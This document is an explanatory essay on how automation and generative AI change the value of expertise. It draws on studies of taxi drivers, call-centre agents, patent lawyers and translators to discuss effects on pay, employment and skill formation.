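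The sizes of the estimates don't fit together very well either. A predicted gain in expertise of one standard deviation went with a measured gain of only about 0.04, but with a pay increase of about 5 per cent. If the whole pay increase came through measured expertise, a full standard deviation of it would have to raise pay by nearly eight times as much as the main estimate implies. Either the vocabulary scores miss most of the real change in expertise, or pay in these occupations also changed for other reasons. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right. It supports the pay prediction fairly well and the employment prediction less well.

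### Did companies just need less bookkeeping?

Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that their assumption of elastic demand may be wrong for accounting clerks. Computers made each clerk more productive, and companies may have had only so many accounts to keep.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the garage advisers lose rather than gain when the machine records repairs. Their pay falls from $1,000 to $750, although fault diagnosis is as scarce a skill as before. If they could earn $800 elsewhere, some would leave. Saturated demand can therefore explain why a trade loses workers, but by itself it lowers pay, whereas accounting clerks' average pay rose by 39 per cent. The most likely explanation is that companies needed fewer clerks and kept the ones who could do the difficult work, which would also account for the absolute fall in their numbers.

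*The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) presents a more general model, in which better machines raise demand for an occupation's workers if buyers respond to a lower price more readily than employers swap workers for machines. Autor and Thompson assume elastic demand and an elasticity of substitution between workers and machines of exactly 1, so in their model better machines help the workers in any job that keeps its hard tasks.

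### If employers split the job

The bundles are also fixed in the model, but an employer can divide a job's tasks among different workers. Once a machine records the repairs, a garage owner might hire somebody at $700 to greet customers and order parts, and share one full-time fault-finder with the garage down the road. The town would then need fewer people who can diagnose faults, even though no machine can diagnose them.

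In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026), employers choose the boundaries of jobs by weighing the expensive time an expert spends on easy tasks against the work another person would have to do to reconstruct what the expert did. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has standard interfaces that let its output pass easily between people, but it can widen a job if running the machine takes knowledge that the jobholder already has.

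Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, also argue that the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. If the bundle is weak, AI can take over one task and leave a narrower job. If it is strong, the worker may keep the whole job and use AI as an aid. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that AI can make jobs either narrower or broader. Checking AI's output often takes less skill and time than doing the work, and the lower skill requirement makes it cheaper to give one person a broad job. A sequence of just four tasks can be divided into jobs in eight ways, and the outcome depends on how much skill and time AI saves and how much coordination is still needed.

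Splitting jobs probably does not overturn the pay prediction. In Gans's model, for a given price of expertise, a job's pay follows its most expert task, so the pay stays with whoever does that task. The employment prediction is more vulnerable, because the number of people in an occupation now depends on where employers draw its boundaries. There is little evidence so far on where they draw them. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), researchers have few direct observations of AI changing which tasks are bundled together in real projects.

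Gans's result also exposes a mismatch between Autor and Thompson's theory, in which the hardest task sets pay, and their data, which measure the average expertise of all the tasks. Suppose the difficulty of a garage task is the number of townspeople who cannot do it: 0 for greeting customers, 20 for recording repairs, 50 for ordering parts and 80 for diagnosing faults. If a machine orders the parts, the average difficulty falls from 37.5 to 33.3, which would suggest a pay cut. But diagnosis is still the hardest task, and the theory predicts that pay will rise to $1,155.

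Licensing can also be a barrier to a job. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the expertise a job requires can depend on occupational licensing. If the town required advisers to hold a diagnostician's licence, a machine that found the faults would not open the job to newcomers until the council changed the rule. The review adds that most models of this kind assume displaced workers move smoothly into other work. They therefore do not account for a clerk who spends a year unemployed.

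### From computers to generative AI

Autor and Thompson suggest applying their model to AI, and nothing in it is specific to computers. But generative AI, unlike older software, can also do many tasks that depend on judgement or tacit knowledge. It may therefore take over the hardest task in a professional job while leaving easier ones, such as carrying boxes or calming a customer, to people.

AI can also lower the skill floor without taking over any task. Hosseini and Lichtinger add this possibility to the model, giving the example of nurse practitioners who use AI guidance to do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. At the garages, an AI assistant that lets 40 people diagnose faults instead of 20 would cut advisers' pay to about $707 if each adviser still handled the same number of repairs. The job would still contain the same four tasks, so comparing task lists would show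 no change.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey conducted the most direct test so far, analysing hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that advertisements fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the specialised ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in wages more cautiously, as an absence of wage gains where AI lowered the expertise required. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the gains elsewhere as "slightly higher wages" over two and a half years.

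Early figures from the consultancy PwC suggest the opposite employment pattern from that of the clerks. PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's method, estimates that AI lowers the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs and raises it in about a quarter. Autor and Thompson's model implies that the jobs becoming more expert should shrink relative to the others, but PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) finds that they are growing faster. The figures are not a clean test of the model because advertisements show how many people employers want to hire, not how many they employ. They would make sense if demand for the more expert work is growing quickly and employers have not yet filled the posts.

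## Taxi drivers after satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps

Taxi drivers used to need more than the ability to drive, which most adults have. They also had to know a large city well enough to find a quick route between any two addresses, which few people do. Satellite navigation took over finding the route, much as computers took over the inventory clerks' calculations. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber then opened the trade to people who had never held a taxi licence.

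### What London drivers memorise

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass the Knowledge of London, now run by the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL). Candidates learn 320 routes from a guide called the Blue Book, the streets within six miles of Charing Cross, and 6,000 places a passenger might name, such as theatres and pubs. They then sit a long series of examinations. According to TfL (2025), the average time to qualify fell from 5.25 years in 2020 to 3 years in 2025. The main fees total about £1,000, so the time required is a greater burden than the fees.

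Good route-finding used to be scarce because it took years of study. A phone now gives almost any driver a good route in seconds, adjusted for traffic, at almost no cost. A driver with the Knowledge may still set off sooner or cope better with a closed road. But passengers can get most of the benefit from an untrained driver with a phone, so the training now adds little value.

### An AI that looks for passengers

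In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied AI Navi, an app designed to help taxi drivers find passengers, which ordinary navigation software does not do. It predicts demand from recent taxi trips and shows drivers of empty taxis the route with the best chance of a customer. Its developer gave it free to about 500 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, for most of December 2019. The data cover 62,309 searches for customers by 520 drivers, who spent 58 per cent of their working time searching.

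Comparing average search times with and without the app is misleading, because drivers switched it on when customers were hard to find. Searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the app and 11.7 without it. Kanazawa and colleagues instead compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for district, date and hour. As a check, they also used the fact that drivers don't choose where their last passenger gets out and are more likely to switch the app on in an unfamiliar district. This gave nearly the same result.

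The app shortened searches by about 5 per cent on average, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 9 per cent. Kanazawa and colleagues measured skill by how quickly each driver had found customers under similar conditions in the previous two months. The least skilled third saved 7.4 per cent of their search time, the middle third 6.1 per cent, and the most skilled third almost nothing. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14 per cent. Skilled drivers followed the suggested routes about as often as the others, so ignoring the advice does not explain their smaller savings. This is expertise levelling, in which a tool narrows the performance gap by helping less skilled workers more. Researchers have since found it among office workers too.

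The gain was small. Less skilled drivers saved about a minute per search, and a 5 per cent cut in search time frees only about 3 per cent of a driver's working time. Drivers used the app in 5 per cent of searches, and 61 per cent of drivers never tried it. Kanazawa and colleagues acknowledge that if every taxi in Yokohama had the app, many drivers might chase the same customers.

In the trial, a tool replaced part of the drivers' skill while the trade stayed closed. Japan did not allow ride-hailing services like Uber at the time, most taxis in the city charged the same fares, and drivers usually kept 45 to 60 per cent of what they collected. Kanazawa and colleagues had no data on wages, but narrowing the skill gap presumably did not by itself lower anyone's pay, since a weaker driver who found customers faster would have earned a little more and a strong driver about the same.

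### Uber arrives in American cities

Uber opened taxi work to more people with an app that matches passengers with self-employed drivers. The company takes a cut of each fare. Almost 40,000 American drivers joined in December 2014, compared with fewer than 1,000 in January 2013.

Uber reached different cities at different times, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, used census survey data on the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. After Uber arrived, the hourly earnings of taxi drivers employed by a company fell by up to 10 per cent relative to cities without it. The published version (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) put the fall at about 10 per cent.

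Berger and colleagues found no sign that employed drivers lost their jobs. They estimated that the hours worked by self-employed drivers rose by almost 50 per cent, though the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no change. Self-employed drivers' hourly incomes rose by up to 10 per cent, probably because the app let them spend more of their time carrying passengers.

That last figure is weak evidence about the people who were already driving taxis, because the survey mixes them with newcomers. The 10 per cent loss leaves out self-employed drivers, who made up most of the trade, with about 163,000 in 2010 compared with 42,000 employees. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) make both criticisms in *Driving the Gig Economy*. They used tax records to follow self-employed drivers who had worked in the trade in both 2009 and 2010, before Uber spread.

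In the same records, the number of self-employed taxi, limousine and ride-hailing drivers rose from about 176,000 in 2010 to 480,000 in 2015, and by 2019 it was more than six times its 2013 level. Driving became a side job for many of them. Three-quarters of those who started in 2016 also earned wages elsewhere that year, and the average newcomer made only $2,110 from driving after expenses.

For the established drivers, the result depended on the city. Many large American cities limited the number of taxis, often by issuing a fixed number of permits called medallions. The table gives the estimated change in annual earnings from driving four years after Uber's arrival, compared with what drivers would otherwise have earned:

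| City | Drivers who earned under $12,000 in 2010 | Drivers who earned $12,000 or more in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on taxi numbers | −$600 | −$1,200 (almost 7%) |
| Limit on taxi numbers, except New York | no loss | about −$400 |
| New York | somewhat higher | somewhat higher |

A loss of 7 per cent is small for a trade in which the number of drivers multiplied. At the elasticity of 2 used for the illustrators, tripling the work for sale would cut its price by 42 per cent. But most new drivers drove only a little, and an app that made rides easier to get probably brought in new passengers.

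The annual figures may also understate the loss, because established drivers seem to have worked more to limit it. Abraham and colleagues roughly estimate from expense claims that, in cities without a cap, these drivers drove about 80 miles more a week four years after Uber arrived. Low-earning drivers in those cities were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the trade in a given year than they would have been without Uber, while high earners were no more likely to leave.

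### Navigation or open entry?

These studies measure the effect of the Uber app and of rules that let its drivers work without a taxi licence. They do not measure the effect of navigation software, which largely cancels out because it was available in all the cities they compare, with or without Uber. Navigation software still mattered, because many of the new drivers could not have found their way around well enough to sell rides without it. It removed the need to know the streets, and the app and loose licensing then let large numbers of people without that knowledge start driving.

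New York is the closest available test of stricter licensing. The city required ride-hailing drivers to take a 24-hour course, pass an exam and a medical, and license their cars as commercial vehicles. Uber's arrival drew in new drivers more slowly there than elsewhere, and established drivers' earnings rose slightly. This is consistent with licensing protecting pay by restricting entry, but one unusual city is weak evidence.

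The results in the other cities with caps are harder to explain. Their caps applied to taxis but not to Uber's cars, and new drivers entered at least as fast as in cities without a cap, yet established drivers lost less. The caps may have left many passengers without a taxi, whom the new drivers could then serve, or much of the benefit of scarcity may have gone to medallion owners, who were not always the drivers. Fortune (2017) described the value of big-city medallions as "cratering", but a driver who rented a taxi from a medallion owner had less of that value to lose.

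### What passengers gained

Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that UberX, Uber's standard service, gave American passengers a consumer surplus of $6.8 billion in 2015. If all 163,000 self-employed drivers of 2010 had lost $1,200 a year, the worst average in the table, their combined loss would have been about $196 million, or 3 per cent of that surplus. This rough comparison leaves out employed drivers and medallion owners, but including them would probably not reverse the result for a typical year. Passengers could have compensated the drivers many times over, but nothing required them to do so.

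Wheelchair users may be worse off if cheaper rides drive taxis out of business. In England, 54 per cent of taxis can carry a wheelchair, compared with 2 per cent of the cars that apps and minicab firms use.

### London's protected licence

London kept the Knowledge as a requirement for taxi drivers and let competitors in under a different licence. According to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026), only taxis may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Private hire vehicles, including Uber's cars, must be booked in advance. Their drivers must know English and pass background checks, medical checks and a test of map skills, but they don't have to pass the Knowledge. Taxi drivers' exclusive right to pick up passengers in the street is worth less now that people can book a car from the kerb in under a minute, instead of telephoning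 an office and waiting.

| London, January 2026 | Taxi drivers | Private hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 16,172 | 104,776 |
| Aged 40 or below | 6.4% | 30.1% |
| Aged 56 or over | 59.2% | 19.9% |

These figures come from *"THE TRADE IS RETIRING"* (2026), an article using TfL's records on the trade news site TaxiPoint. By late July the number of private hire drivers had reached 111,263, according to TaxiPoint's *HUGE RISE* (2026).

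TfL also sets taxi fares, so competition cannot push down the metered price of a ride. In 2026 it raised them by an average of 4.01 per cent, which *LONDON TAXI FARES TO RISE AS CABBIE NUMBERS HIT 50 YEAR LOW* (2026), from the trade magazine PHTM, called a "desperate move" to keep drivers. The licence protects what drivers charge but does not guarantee them passengers. TfL's *Review of taxi (black cab) fares and tariffs 2025* (2025) describes having to balance fair pay for drivers against fares that put passengers off.

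Reliable figures for what London drivers earn are hard to find. TfL bases its fare reviews on an index that combines a driver's running costs with average national earnings. TaxiPoint reports that running costs in the 2026 index were £36,179 a year, or 43.8 per cent of the total. That leaves about £46,400 for earnings, a benchmark for setting fares that would rise with national pay even if taxi drivers' incomes were falling. Private hire drivers' representatives told the London Assembly's transport committee about extreme competition for fares and some 16-hour days. They have an interest in stressing hardship, but their account is plausible because so many drivers are competing for work.

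The number of people willing to learn the Knowledge is more informative. TaxiPoint's *Knowledge of London applicant numbers show PROMISING signs of improvement* (2025) reports that 1,315 people began in 2015, after which numbers fell sharply. TfL counted only 440 applications in 2022. Training takes years, so a fall in applicants reduces the number of drivers only years later. TaxiPoint's *London taxi driver numbers fall further despite rise in new applicants* (2026) reports that the number of drivers fell by 10 per cent, from 24,914 in 2009/10 to 22,337 in 2019/20, and then by another 28 per cent, to 15,978 in April 2026. The pandemic and retirements explain part of the second fall, so it cannot all be attributed to ride-hailing.

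Applications have since recovered to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025, and 1,390 people were studying that November. The skill has also become easier to acquire, so the recovery doesn't necessarily mean it has become more valuable. Candidates now qualify about two years sooner than in 2020. Since February 2025, examiners have asked only about places on the official list of 6,000, whereas National Geographic (2014) put the number of landmarks to learn at 20,000.

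Admiration for the skill has held up better than the number of drivers. In TaxiPoint's *Mayor of London defends Knowledge funding model*, Sadiq Khan calls the Knowledge the main reason people around the world hold London's taxi drivers in "high esteem". Khan chairs the authority that runs the test, but plenty of Londoners, including many Uber customers, would agree with him.

Ireland also still tests applicants on their knowledge of the area. *Very high failure rate in taxi driver entry tests* (Foxe, 2026) reports that applicants failed more than 8,100 of nearly 11,800 taxi entry tests in 2025. A test like this can keep a skill scarce long after a phone can supply it, but only for work that the law reserves for people who pass.

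A driverless taxi would remove the need for the driver as well as the driver's knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), the self-driving cars that Uber and the British company Wayve were running in London in November 2026 still carried licensed drivers, and full rules for driverless services were planned for 2027.

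## Call-centre agents and patent lawyers given AI assistants

Generative AI assistants have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger office workers, as the Yokohama app did on a smaller scale for taxi drivers. Most experiments measure only what people produce with the tool. In a 2026 trial, researchers also tested patent lawyers without it. The less experienced lawyers, whose drafts had improved most with the tool, showed no gain in skill on average.

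### A staggered roll-out in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The customers owned small businesses in the United States, and 89 per cent of the agents worked abroad, mainly in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

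The AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agents could see the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The developer built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than those available now.

Most of the roll-out took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents had to attend a three-hour online session before they could use the tool, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. On average, 5 per cent of a team had it in October 2020 and 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use a difference-in-differences method to compare agents who had just received the tool with agents still waiting for it.

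Before they got access to the AI assistant, call-centre agents solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. Adjusting only for date and location gives an increase of 0.47, or 24 per cent, but this is too high because the agents who received the tool were already better than those who never did. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record, and allowing for growing experience, gives an increase of 0.30, or 15 per cent. Agents finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. On average, customers were as satisfied as before.

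| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | no significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | no change |

The most skilled fifth of agents handled slightly more chats an hour with the tool, but they solved a slightly smaller share of the problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These agents may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves.

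Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose in every skill group after the tool arrived. A useless tool could seem to help weak agents, because those who score badly in one period often do better in the next by chance, but chance would also make the top agents' output fall.

### Copying the best agents

The developer trained the assistant on past chats labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents often cannot explain what they do well, such as knowing when to ask one more question before proposing a fix, but a language model can pick up such habits from examples. Newcomers therefore see suggestions close to what a strong agent would have written, most of which would be familiar to strong agents.

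Other results fit this explanation. Weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents after the roll-out. Agents who followed the suggestions most in their first month gained nearly 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for those who followed them least, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The tool saved the most time, about 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, and about 10 per cent on the most common ones, which agents presumably already knew how to solve.

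The tool also helped new agents become good at the job faster. New agents without it solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took 8 to 10 months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and were solving more than 3 an hour after five months. An employer who lost an experienced agent could therefore train a replacement much faster, which is a step towards making agents' labour a commodity.

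### What happened to pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not observe changes in wages. They report that agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay.

Suppose an agent earns $100 a day, including a $30 bonus proportional to the number of problems solved. If a weak agent solves 36 per cent more problems, their daily pay rises by about $11. If the company then raises its targets by 15 per cent to match the new average, the weak agent's gain shrinks to about $5.50, and a top agent whose output has not changed loses about $4. The company could keep most of the gain without cutting anyone's hourly wage.

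The top agents supplied the most valuable training data and got the least help from the tool. The study cannot show whether they received anything in return. Their bargaining position probably weakened, because the tool gave every new colleague part of what had made them unusual. But the company still needs them because it continues to train the tool on their chats. Over time, top agents followed the tool's suggestions more often, which leaves fewer original replies for training later versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a long-term risk, but found no decline in the tool's performance during the study.

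Some of the benefits to agents did not depend on pay. Customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. In the longer run, pay and employment depend on how the company responds. It might hire more novices because they are now more productive, or buy a better system that answers customers without an agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data cannot show which is more likely.

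### Levelling in other experiments

Experiments in 2023 on office writing, consulting, programming and law exams also found that weaker participants gained the most. The consulting experiment, which used GPT-4, found that AI could make answers worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Much better models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do today.

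In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

The size of such gains depends partly on what the graders reward. In a 2026 trial at Bocconi University in Milan, 1,053 first-year students worked on a 45-minute business case. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on work and education, access to ChatGPT raised their average score by 0.86 points, from 2.09 on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made the students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores. If a marking scheme mainly rewards polished standard answers, a tool that only improves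 polish will appear to close a gap in ability.

### When a novice cannot tell a good answer from a bad one

Generative AI can also favour skilled workers, as earlier computers often did, if users have to judge its answers. Less skilled workers can benefit more if the answers are ready to use.

Suppose a novice's work scores 40 out of 100 without help and an expert's scores 80. An AI tool usually produces a draft that scores 70, but sometimes produces a plausible-looking one that scores only 20. The novice can't tell the two apart and submits whatever the tool produces. The expert improves the good drafts to 90 and replaces the bad ones with new drafts that score 80.

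| Share of bad drafts | Novice's average score | Novice's gain | Expert's average score | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | +30 | 90 | +10 |
| 25% | 57.5 | +17.5 | 87.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 45 | +5 | 85 | +5 |
| 75% | 32.5 | −7.5 | 82.5 | +2.5 |

A reliable AI tool narrows the gap between novices and experts. But when more than half of its drafts are bad, the expert gains more than the novice, and when more than 60 per cent are bad, the novice would do better without it. The call-centre assistant probably made few bad suggestions, partly because it made none when it had too few past chats to learn from.

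Better models move more work towards the top row, but they can also reduce what the expert adds. At a conference in October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. This is plausible, though companies that buy a lot of patent drafting have an interest in believing it. If the AI's draft is better than the lawyer's own, the lawyer adds value only by finding the errors that remain in it.

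People do not always look for errors, even when they could. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how AI affects the growth of expertise, describes an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically and was almost always wrong. Participants suspended judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI and 1 per cent of the time with it. Rewarding accuracy raised the rate with AI, but it stayed far below the rate without AI. The experiment does not show how people treat advice that is usually right.

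Experience seems to change how people use these tools. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or delegated the work and checked it superficially. But people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished. An employer who counts only completed tasks will therefore reward ways of working that teach people less.

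### The patent lawyer trial

A patent's claims define what it protects, so one careless word can be expensive. Words such as "must" and "essential" can narrow the protection unnecessarily, so patent lawyers call them "patent profanity". Learning to write claims that hold up in court takes years of supervised practice.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Park (2026) describes the method in detail in a Korean article, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing assistant, and left 43 without it. InFlow could rewrite sentences, insert text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Its default chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro during the trial, which is much newer than GPT-3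 but no longer among the strongest models.

The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an imaginary inventor's notes after about 10 days and again after about 90, and those with access to InFlow could use it. The second time, all the lawyers also corrected a draft full of errors without using AI. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used the tool. Their grades agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.59.

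| Test | Lawyers who completed it (without / with access) | Lead of lawyers with access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting with AI, 10 days | 35 / 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting with AI, 90 days | 31 / 67 | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft without AI, 90 days | 29 / 62 | 0.32 |

A lead of 0.34 standard deviations corresponds to a rise of about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers. Juniors (defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors in drafting, which matches the levelling in the call centre.

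On the test without AI, however, seniors who had used the tool outscored other seniors by 0.45 standard deviations, according to The Signal. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Rodchenko, adds that these juniors had both more strong scores and more weak ones. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks the seniors learned from the tool because they already had a mental framework for judging its suggestions.

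### How strong is the evidence on juniors?

Only 24 juniors took the test without AI, 17 who had used the tool and 7 who had not. A simple comparison of groups this small has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The trial could therefore have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' 0.45, or a substantial loss. The difference between juniors and seniors could also be due to chance. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, and a trial of that size would have given a clearer answer.

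The lawyers took the correction test only once, at the end, so the seniors' "gain" means they scored higher than similar lawyers, not that they improved on their own earlier scores. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, and about two-thirds of each group completed the test, so there is no obvious sign that dropouts distorted it.

It is less clear what the test measured. An AI had generated the flawed draft, and the lawyers with access had spent three months reading AI-generated text. Some of their lead may come from knowing which mistakes to expect, which is useful but narrower than better legal judgement. Correcting drafts is also closer to a senior lawyer's ordinary work than to a junior's. Nobody tested whether the juniors had become better or worse at drafting without the tool, the skill they were supposed to be learning.

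Google ran the trial and paid its direct costs, six of the seven authors work for Google, and the law firms do patent work for the company. Google would presumably have preferred to find that its tool trains juniors, so the disappointing result for juniors is more credible than a favourable one would have been. The improvement in the drafts lacks this added credibility because it is a result Google presumably wanted.

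### When people learn from the tool

The call-centre study used outages of the AI system to examine whether agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents who had used the tool still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first got access. The improvement was small if the outage came after one month of use and clear if it came after three. Only agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start improved. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The data for individual chats also show only how long each one took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

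Even so, these agents seem to have learned something from the tool, although many had little experience. Faster feedback is a likely reason they differed from the junior lawyers. An agent who tries a suggested question sees within a minute whether it helps the customer, while a junior lawyer who accepts a badly worded claim may not discover the mistake until a court case years later, unless a senior colleague catches it.

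What people use the tool for also seems to matter. In the podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the law professors who ran the GPT-4 trial, discussed a later randomised trial with law students. Students who used AI early on, while working through unfamiliar legal material, did better later even without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only experienced people can learn from AI, though the students may just have understood that material better. The blog Midwest Frontier AI, describing what appears to be the same trial, reports that AI helped the weakest students and may have made the strongest students' work worse. The researchers also warned that skills may decline with long-term use.

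*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) cites an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a similar result, that people who follow satellite directions learn less about an area than people who use a map. In both cases the tool can supply the answer that the learner would otherwise have to work out.

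### The supply of future experts

Experienced patent lawyers can use AI well partly because they learned to draft without it. *The Capability Transfer* builds a model in which expertise forms only through unassisted practice on work the tool cannot do. If the tool's advice is usually right, a junior can sensibly accept it in each case, but a junior who accepts it every time misses the practice needed to become an expert.

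The patent trial gives this argument limited support. On average, juniors with the tool did neither better nor worse than juniors without it, so the trial did not show that AI erodes skill. It also lasted only three months, while lawyers in the study counted as senior after seven years.

If AI did slow juniors' learning, the shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a group of firms has 125 expert reviewers, who each stay in the role for 25 years. Every year five retire and five juniors replace them. If only three juniors a year become experts, the group still has 115 experts after five years, and managers may not notice the change. After 25 years it has 75. London's taxi trade had a similar delay between the fall in applicants and the fall in drivers.

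If the elasticity of demand for experts is 2, a 40 per cent fall in their number would raise the pay of those who remain by about 29 per cent. Clients would pay more for a review or go without one. This assumes that AI does not also take over the reviewing. If it does, the shortage may not matter much, although it would be harder to find anyone able to confirm that the AI reviews well.

A firm has little reason to prevent such a shortage on its own. It benefits from a better draft today, whereas a junior who learned too little becomes a problem years later, possibly for another employer. AI also makes the problem harder to see, because a partner can no longer tell from a good draft whether the junior understands it. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) suggests that firms assess understanding separately, for example by having juniors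 explain the reasoning behind a draft or review a prepared example before consulting the assistant. The trial did not test whether either practice helps juniors learn.

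## Translators paid to correct machine output

Many translators now earn part of their living by correcting AI drafts, which the trade calls post-editing. Agencies, which pass work from clients to freelancers, used to send translators only the original text. Now they often run the text through translation software first and pay the translator to check the result against the original and fix it.

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) cites industry data showing that post-editing had become the dominant way of translating by 2020, before ChatGPT was released. In China, translation companies now post-edit about 40 per cent of their tasks and deliver nearly 30 per cent without human work, according to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026).

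### What post-editing pays per hour

Agencies usually pay translators a fixed price per word of the original text, so a translator's hourly income is that price multiplied by the number of words they finish in an hour. Correcting machine output, known as post-editing, usually increases the number of words finished per hour but lowers the price per word.

Terribile measured how fast 879 freelancers worked on 90 million words for one company, TranslateMedia, between 2019 and mid-2021. On average, post-editing was 66 per cent faster than translating from scratch. It was 130 per cent faster from English to French and 7 per cent slower from English to Swedish.

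Agencies paid freelancers in Belgium an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, according to a 2024 survey reported in *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025). For English to French, the averages were €0.09 and €0.05 (Girletti and Lefer, 2025, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*).

The table assumes a translator who translates 500 words an hour from scratch, the middle of Terribile's typical range for English to French. The last row applies the average Belgian prices to a draft that slows the translator down by 7 per cent.

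| | Words an hour, from scratch → post-editing | Price per word | Hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 500 → 1,150 | €0.09 → €0.05 | €45.00 → €57.50 |
| Average of all languages | 500 → 830 | €0.10 → €0.06 | €50.00 → €49.80 |
| Post-editing 7% slower | 500 → 465 | €0.10 → €0.06 | €50.00 → €27.90 |

If post-editing multiplies a translator's speed by s, a price cut of 1 − 1/s leaves hourly income unchanged. A translator who works twice as fast earns the same per hour if the price halves. For one who works 66 per cent faster, the break-even cut is 40 per cent, almost exactly the Belgian discount. The match is partly luck, since the speeds and prices come from different people in different years. Most of TranslateMedia's texts were marketing copy, and the company picked suitable texts for post-editing, so part of the speed gain may come from easier texts.

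The table also overstates hourly income because TranslateMedia's software left out pauses of more than two minutes, which included much of the time translators spent looking things up. Suppose 500 words need 15 minutes of research with either method. The English-to-French translator then earns €36.00 an hour translating from scratch and €36.50 post-editing, so the gain nearly disappears. At the average speeds and prices, hourly income falls from €40.00 to €35.20.

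A translator whose hourly earnings stay the same still needs 66 per cent more words to fill the same week. If the agency has no more to send, the translator's weekly income falls by 40 per cent, though they gain some free time.

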